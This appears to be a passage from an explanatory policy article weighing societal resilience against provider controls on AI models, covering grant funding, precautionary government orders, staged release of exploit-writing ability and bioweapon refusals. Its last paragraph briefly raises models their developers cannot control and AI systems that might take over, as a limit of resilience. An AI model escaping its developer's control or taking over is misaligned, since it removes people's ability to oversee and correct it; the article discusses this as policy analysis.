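Companies tend to invest too little in protecting societal systems because a company that makes a power grid safer, for example, gets only a small part of the benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for this work, while OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion to causes that include resilience, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't specify how much will go to resilience. Governments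 could pay for the protection themselves or charge the providers for some of it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also blame politics, because resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order.

### Does resilience make provider controls unnecessary?

Kapoor and Narayanan think limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they mainly object to what they call extraordinary interventions, which typically restrict something because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of making laws.

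The June order to Anthropic had all three features. A law requiring providers to refuse help with biological weapons would also be precautionary and would burden companies that had harmed nobody, but a legislature would have debated it and most customers would never notice it. Their argument therefore allows many of the duties that a legislature might give providers, though a permanent government veto over every new model would be much harder to justify under it.

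More resilient software could gradually replace some of these controls on hacking. A provider could withhold a new model's ability to write exploits until the makers of important software had used the model to find and fix flaws and had distributed the fixes. It could then offer the ability more widely. Hospitals that can't install the fixes would still be at risk, but withholding the ability for longer would help them only until an open-weight model had the same ability.

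The case for keeping provider controls is stronger for biological weapons, because few customers need the most dangerous help and one successful attack could kill many people. Better screening and disease monitoring would still reduce the harm if a provider made a mistake or someone used a downloaded model.

Resilience helps least against a model that its own developer can't control. Toner, who favours adaptation over permanent limits on access, says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that might take over. Hospitals and software makers can prepare for attacks in general, but they can't find out what an unreleased model is doing inside the company that built it. That requires inspectors with access to the company.
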